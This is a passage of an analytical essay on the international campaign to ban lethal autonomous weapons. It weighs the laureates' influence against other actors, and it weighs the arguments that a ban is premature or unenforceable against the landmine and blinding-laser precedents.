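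Williams's own language is harder to trace. At the launch she spoke of "a fundamental moral line". The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The resemblance is weak evidence of her influence, because people talk about moral lines in many fields and the UN and the Red Cross could have used the expression without getting it from her.

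### Other explanations

The November 2013 decision had several likely causes. *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report published a year earlier, gave journalists and diplomats a detailed legal argument to respond to. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, recommended that states halt the development and use of these weapons while an expert panel studied them. Governments debated his report at the UN Human Rights Council that May, so the subject was already before the UN when the French ambassador who chaired that year's CCW meeting proposed that the CCW take it up.

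Heyns's report probably did more to get governments to respond than the laureates could have done at this stage. Governments can ignore a press conference, but a special rapporteur reports to a body they sit on, so they had to decide what to say. Human Rights Watch's share of the credit is harder to separate from Williams's, because she contributed to its report.

The scientists' open letters came later. Thousands of researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics, including Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, signed one in July 2015, and the founders of more than 100 technology companies wrote to the CCW in 2017. Like the laureates' statement, the letters cannot explain why the talks started. But they gave the campaign support from people who knew how the technology worked, which the peace laureates could not provide.

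The Red Cross and Austria have the strongest claims to credit for the votes since 2023. The Red Cross called for binding rules in May 2021. In October 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, and the First Committee voted on Austria's resolution less than a month later. As a government, Austria can table resolutions and draft mandates, which campaigners can only ask for. It also hosted a conference of more than 140 states in Vienna in April 2024. By Automated Decision Research's count, only Russia spoke more often than Austria at the expert group's March 2026 session.

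War has also made the subject more urgent. NPR reports that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to the UN, although people still controlled them remotely. Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The fighting has increased support for rules, but it has shown armies how useful these weapons could be. That may be one reason the opposition has hardened as well as the majority.

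Nobel laureates are still involved in the diplomacy. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum in New York that September, at which ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in November. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes several winners of the peace prize, sponsored the forum along with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and the Future of Life Institute, but the Nobel Women's Initiative did not.

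### What researchers have found about the campaign

In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter examines why campaigners take up some causes and neglect others. The book draws on surveys and focus groups with staff of humanitarian and human rights organisations, and on case studies that include autonomous weapons. Carpenter argues that a few large, well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. When one of them adopts a cause, others follow and governments start to take it seriously. The merits of the cause matter to the gatekeepers, but so do their relationships with one another and with the people proposing it.

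Human Rights Watch was the gatekeeper on autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey and his colleagues had warned about the weapons for years with little success, but interest in the subject grew rapidly within months of the organisation's report.

If Carpenter is right, Williams may have had her greatest influence before the campaign existed. She called for a ban 19 months before Human Rights Watch did, and she very likely discussed it with Steve Goose, her husband and the head of its arms division. The Nobel Women's Initiative played no known part in Human Rights Watch's decision, so the credit would belong to Williams alone, and her influence would have come more from her marriage to Goose and their two decades of working together than from the prize. Her influence on the decision is an inference, though, and Mary Wareham said the division had not started sooner because it lacked the time and money.

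In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign's strategy with those of the successful campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, and argued that it had borrowed too much from them. A landmine is a particular kind of object that a treaty can name, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many different weapons, so it is much harder to say what a ban would cover.

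Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign relied too heavily on the argument that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because better technology might one day solve that problem. They recommended that campaigners demand human control over the use of force and base the demand on human dignity. The campaign has since moved partly in this direction by changing its goal.

Their study compares three cases and relies on interpretation, so it cannot measure what any one member contributed. But it complicates the case for crediting Williams. Her main qualification was her experience of the landmine campaign, and if Rosert and Sauer are right, some of that experience misdirected the new campaign.

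### Public opinion

The campaign commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey public opinion on autonomous weapons. In 2018, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed their use in war, and in December 2020 the figure was 62% across 28 countries.

These polls show that the campaign's position was popular, but not whether the laureates made it so. Ipsos did not compare people who had heard the laureates' appeal with people who had not, and it has no baseline from before 2012. Most people may dislike the idea of a machine deciding to kill someone as soon as a pollster describes it. Opposition also hardly changed between the two surveys, one taken before Williams's burst of publicity in 2019 and the other after it.

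In any case, public opinion did not decide policy. In the 2018 survey, 52% of Americans and 59% of Russians opposed autonomous weapons, yet their governments are now the main obstacles to a treaty.

### Why the talks stayed in the CCW

Williams and Human Rights Watch urged governments to write the treaty outside the CCW with whichever states were willing, as governments had done for landmines. Governments have not done so, though not for lack of supporters. About twice as many governments backed binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026 as publicly backed a landmine ban when Canada called for a treaty.

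No government has been willing to do what Canada did. Austria is the obvious candidate, but in October 2026 it joined six other states in proposing negotiations inside the CCW. Brazil's joint statement also specified "negotiations within the CCW", and the First Committee addressed its resolution to the same forum. The 163 states that voted for the resolution have not said they would attend a conference elsewhere.

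Many governments want the major military powers to take part in negotiations. The landmine treaty had a large effect without those powers because dozens of the countries that joined had mines to give up. Far fewer countries are developing advanced autonomous weapons, and several of the most important ones oppose a treaty, so negotiations among willing states might leave out most of the weapons. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules would be effective only if states with advanced technology took part.

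The CCW also keeps making just enough progress to discourage anyone from leaving. Once it had adopted a weak protocol on landmines, supporters of a ban had nothing more to wait for. Its experts on autonomous weapons have never reached a similar endpoint. They received new mandates in 2021, 2023 and 2026, each slightly more ambitious than the last. A government that left now would have to explain why it could not wait for the report due in 2028.

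Belgium warned before the conference that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW, and Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a separate process. If the expert group's 2028 report does not recommend a protocol, the case for a separate process will be much stronger.

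## Was a ban premature or unenforceable?

The governments that blocked a treaty may have had good reasons. From the start, critics told the campaign that a ban would be premature and unenforceable. If the critics were right, the lack of a treaty is weak evidence against the laureates' influence, because no endorsement could have secured one.

### The case that it was too early

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) responded to *Losing Humanity* within three months of its publication, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He called a ban premature because "No such weapons have even left the drawing board." Yet he also described the Patriot and Aegis missile defences, which American forces had operated for years and which fit the Pentagon definition he was using. He did not count them because people supervise them. According to *False Rubicons*, another critique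 of the campaign, weapons that select and attack targets on their own have existed since 1980, and the campaign could not say which of them it would ban.

These objections are inconsistent with each other. If "autonomous weapon" means anything that selects and attacks targets, such weapons had existed for decades and a ban was, if anything, late. If it means only unsupervised machines, Schmitt was right about 2013, but a ban would not have taken away any weapons armies already had. The campaigners were inconsistent too. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memo to diplomats, describes fully autonomous weapons as not existing yet, although the Harpy, which the campaign's coordinator later named as a weapon it opposed, was already in service.

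Some opponents of a ban rejected the argument for waiting. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Anderson and Waxman called it "shortsighted and faulty", because engineers would soon settle on designs that were hard to change. They wanted the United States to develop standards for its own weapons and persuade other countries to adopt them, without a treaty. Anderson (2017) asked why governments were in such a hurry over "merely hypothetical" weapons when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which countries were already using. That comparison arguably helps the campaign, because armies are less willing to give up a weapon once they rely on it.

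Schmitt's legal argument was stronger. He thought that most autonomous weapons, like rifles, were lawful weapons that could be used unlawfully. A machine that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack tanks in an empty desert, but an operator who sent it into a town would be committing a war crime. The law also requires an attacker to choose the available weapon that endangers civilians least, so an army could not use a robot where a human-controlled weapon would do the same job with less harm. According to Chansoria (2015), the British Foreign Office also saw no need for a prohibition because existing law "already provides sufficient regulation".

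Schmitt's last rule has a large exception. It does not apply if the human-controlled weapon would put its operator at significant risk, and protecting soldiers is one of the main reasons to use robots. Governments also review the legality of their own weapons, but Schmitt doubted that these reviews would delay development. Human Rights Watch replied that general principles leave too much room for interpretation. It quoted Sweden, which had made the same point about blinding lasers in 1994 even though it thought they were already illegal. This is a good argument for specific rules, but those rules need not amount to a ban.

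### Whether robots might spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose work the US Army partly funded, made the humanitarian case against a ban. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he argued that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure of a target because it need not protect itself. He also argued that robots feel no fear or desire for revenge, and that they may one day have better sensors than any soldier.

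Arkin and Schmitt both cited the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Schmitt, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The case shows that instruments can read an aircraft's movements more reliably than frightened people, but not that a machine would have recognised the airliner as civilian.

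Arkin had tested a prototype only in simulation and expected success to come "not soon and not easily". Meanwhile, 272 engineers and scientists from 37 countries signed a statement calling for a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Should machines be permitted to take a human life?* (2014) quotes their view that there was no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately enough. Neither side had battlefield results, so they were arguing about who had to prove what before armies went ahead with the weapons.

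Some campaigners would have objected to autonomous weapons however well they performed. Williams's "fundamental moral line" rules out letting a machine decide to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Anyone who accepts that principle has no reason to wait for more evidence before supporting a ban. Anderson and Waxman admitted that this objection was difficult to answer, since people either accept the principle or don't.

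Arkin supported the moratorium that the UN rapporteur Christof Heyns had proposed, and said he was "not averse" to a ban. A moratorium on deployment would have let research continue, and so kept open the possibility of weapons that spare civilians. But Anderson, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued that a moratorium would be as hard to define as a ban and would mainly attract the countries with the least to give up.

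In September 2020, France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States were still telling the expert group that a treaty would be "premature", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. France has since changed its position, and NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) lists it among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The United States now objects to binding rules as such, rather than to their timing.

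### The blinding-laser precedent

The campaign answered the charge that a ban was premature mainly by pointing out that governments had already banned a weapon before anyone used it. In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. According to Human Rights Watch's memo, these lasers were close to mass production, and the Red Cross expected them to cost no more than a rifle. China and the United States were both developing them.

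The ban on blinding lasers also looked unlikely at first. Sweden proposed prohibiting anti-personnel lasers at two UN meetings in 1988, without success. A document in the ICRC's casebook cites this failure as a sign that governments did not support a ban, but they adopted the protocol seven years later. Human Rights Watch hoped for faster progress on autonomous weapons, with a negotiating mandate in December 2016 and a treaty within two years.

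In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons had too little in common for the ban on one to guide a ban on the other. She combined two studies of past weapons bans into a list of twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective, that armies have another way to do the same job, that the ban is narrow, and that others can identify violations. Blinding lasers met many of the conditions. Armies could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily or to aim other weapons, so they knew what they were giving up and it wasn't much. Crootof found that autonomous weapons met only one condition, the existence of an active campaign against them.

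Human Rights Watch had conceded that autonomous weapons were a much broader class and might transform warfare, but it argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof replied that governments are less willing to give up such weapons. Both points are reasonable, but Crootof's better predicts what governments would do, and the later opposition of the United States, Russia and Israel supports it. The list is dated on one point, commitment by governments, because far more of them now support binding rules than did in 2015.

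Crootof wrote that governments "may be willing to regulate what they will not prohibit" and should negotiate a framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and the spread of the weapons.

### What the fighting in Ukraine changed

By 2026 it was hard to call autonomous weapons hypothetical, although the evidence from recent wars is mixed. NPR reported in November that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and that some experts thought weapons that could choose and kill targets on their own were months away. That conflicts with the reports Løvold cited of autonomous weapons killing civilians in Ukraine. Outsiders may struggle to tell which account is right, because a drone that loses its radio link and attacks anyway looks much like one under human control.

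The claim that autonomous weapons did not exist is wrong even leaving Ukraine aside, at least on a broad definition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts anti-radiation missiles, some anti-tank weapons, automatic missile defences and many loitering munitions as autonomous.

The same evidence shows that the pre-emptive ban the laureates endorsed in 2014 is no longer possible for all autonomous weapons, because some are already in use. Armies that have come to depend on some of these weapons will resist giving them up. If NPR's account is correct, a ban could still be pre-emptive for narrower categories, such as machines that hunt individual people without supervision.

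Anderson and Waxman's warning about designs becoming fixed now looks more accurate than Schmitt's advice to wait. Even so, governments might not have agreed to a ban in 2013, because they understood the weapons less well then and the countries developing them had the same reasons to refuse as they do now.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

Anderson and Waxman thought armies would adopt autonomy in small steps. At first a robot might identify a possible target and wait for a soldier to approve the shot. A later version might fire unless the soldier stopped it, and the next might require approval only when it predicted civilian casualties. A treaty would have to forbid one of these steps and allow the one before it.

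Governments have an incentive to define autonomous weapons in a way that excludes their own. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who supports a ban, recounts that British delegates reserved the word "autonomous" for machines with nearly human abilities. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots applied the word to any machine that performs a task without immediate human intervention. In 2019 China backed a treaty on "fully autonomous" weapons but wanted governments to agree on a definition first, according to the campaign.

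Wallach proposed that governments start from the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, then negotiate exceptions for systems such as missile defences. A country that wanted an exception would have to show that it could control the weapon. This would get talks started, but governments would then have the same dispute over each exception.

Even with a perfect definition, a ban would be difficult to enforce. Suppose an army has two drones, each with a camera, a small warhead and software that recognises armoured vehicles. One sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval before attacking. The other attacks as soon as it finds a vehicle. Only the second is an autonomous weapon, but an inspector who took both apart would find the same parts. Wallach wrote that the difference might be "a few lines of code or a switch", which the army could change once the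 inspector had left.

An inspector could ask to read the weapon's software, but armies guard it closely because an enemy who understood it could defeat the weapon. Wreckage from an attack would not show whether anyone had approved the strike; only the army's own records would. Those records would show human approval even if the operator had only two seconds to look at each picture and approved them all, which would not be meaningful control.

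Anderson and Waxman pointed out that software has the advantage of preserving its designers' decisions in a form that investigators can examine. That would help a government check its own forces, but not those of a rival that refused to hand over the code.

The technology's civilian uses also complicate a ban. Human Rights Watch answered that a ban would cover only work intended for autonomous weapons or useful for nothing else, and noted that the 1995 protocol had not stopped surgeons from using lasers to correct eyesight. This addresses the worry that a ban would hold back civilian technology, but not Wallach's worry that almost anyone could build these weapons from civilian parts.

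An army that violated a ban might also gain an advantage, because an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, but this is useless against a drone that doesn't need the operator's approval. Anderson and Waxman expected the countries most likely to build such weapons to stay out of a treaty, and so far they have been right about several of the most important ones. Schmitt went further and thought it unlikely that any state would seriously consider a ban while the weapons were so poorly understood, but five states had called for one by May 2014.

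Some campaigners, including Liz O'Sullivan, accept that enforcement matters. O'Sullivan, a technology worker, left her job over autonomous weapons and later helped the campaign explain the technology to diplomats. In *Meet Liz O'Sullivan, USA*, an interview on the Nobel Women's Initiative's website, she says that a treaty "would need to be auditable and enforceable", but she does not explain how an auditor would tell the two drones apart.

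### What landmines show about stigma

Campaigners usually answer that a ban can work without inspectors if it makes a weapon shameful to use. Human Rights Watch suggested that stigma had helped keep blinding lasers out of every army, including those of countries outside the protocol. The effect of stigma is hard to test in that case because the lasers were never very useful. Landmines are a better test because armies had used them for decades.

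The Mine Ban Treaty seemed to influence some countries that never joined. NPR notes that the United States stayed out but over time stopped deploying anti-personnel mines and reduced its stockpile. But American policy had other causes too, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Russia, which also never joined, has laid huge numbers of them there.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted the option of mining their borders. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a country withdraw during a war.

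The five countries that withdrew did so openly, after parliamentary votes, rather than secretly building up stocks while remaining members. This suggests they took the treaty seriously as law. But their withdrawal also shows that stigma is weakest in countries that expect to be invaded, which have the most reason to want the weapon. More than 150 countries remain in the treaty, and most of them face no such threat.

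Stigma would probably restrain autonomous weapons less than it restrains mines, because they are more useful to a modern army and outsiders would find it harder to prove that anyone had used them. A mine in the ground is evidence of a violation, and so is a soldier with a laser injury, but someone killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone killed by a piloted one. Wallach expected armies to hide their use of autonomy, and without proof, campaigners cannot shame a government for using it.

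### From a ban to two tiers

The campaigners changed their demand in stages. Human Rights Watch's *Dangers Killer Robots and Need Preemptive Ban* (2016) argues that "only an absolute ban" would address all its concerns. By November 2019 Article 36, one of the campaign's founding members, was also arguing, in *Targeting People* (2019), for a narrower prohibition on using autonomous weapons against people. A year later the campaign adopted the goal of a treaty that would both prohibit "machines that determine whom to kill" and require meaningful human control over any use of force.

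Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) describes a proposal from ten countries that wanted a treaty, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, those that target people, and those that are too unpredictable or too hard to oversee. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General backed the Red Cross's two-tier proposal in a joint appeal with the organization's president.

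This change is a substantial concession to the critics. A two-tier treaty is based on the view, as Schmitt argued, that some autonomous weapons are lawful and useful. It also means that negotiators do not have to place every missile defence on one side of a single line. Crootof recommended a similar approach in 2015.

Supporters of the two-tier approach still want new legal duties, so they have not conceded that existing law is enough. The United States still refuses such duties. Anderson and Waxman opposed both treaties that banned autonomous weapons and treaties that only regulated them, because they expected the technology to outpace any binding text.

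The prohibition on targeting people keeps the most of what the laureates asked for, since they objected mainly to machines that kill people. It has had some support from the other side. *False Rubicons* proposed a moratorium on weapons designed mainly to kill people. The American policy of 2012, which Schmitt quotes, allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and vehicles but excluded "selecting humans as targets". The policy was not a ban, because commanders could seek special approval to exceed its limits, but the Pentagon had seen a reason to treat human targets differently.

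That prohibition is now in doubt because the text the expert group agreed on in September 2026 does not ban any type of weapon. On 3 December, less than two weeks after the review conference ended, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) called on governments to "revisit" a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to define than one on autonomy in general, though negotiators would still have to decide whether it covered attacks on vehicles with people inside. Compliance would be no easier to verify, because an army could reprogram a drone to recognise people instead of tanks without changing how it looks.
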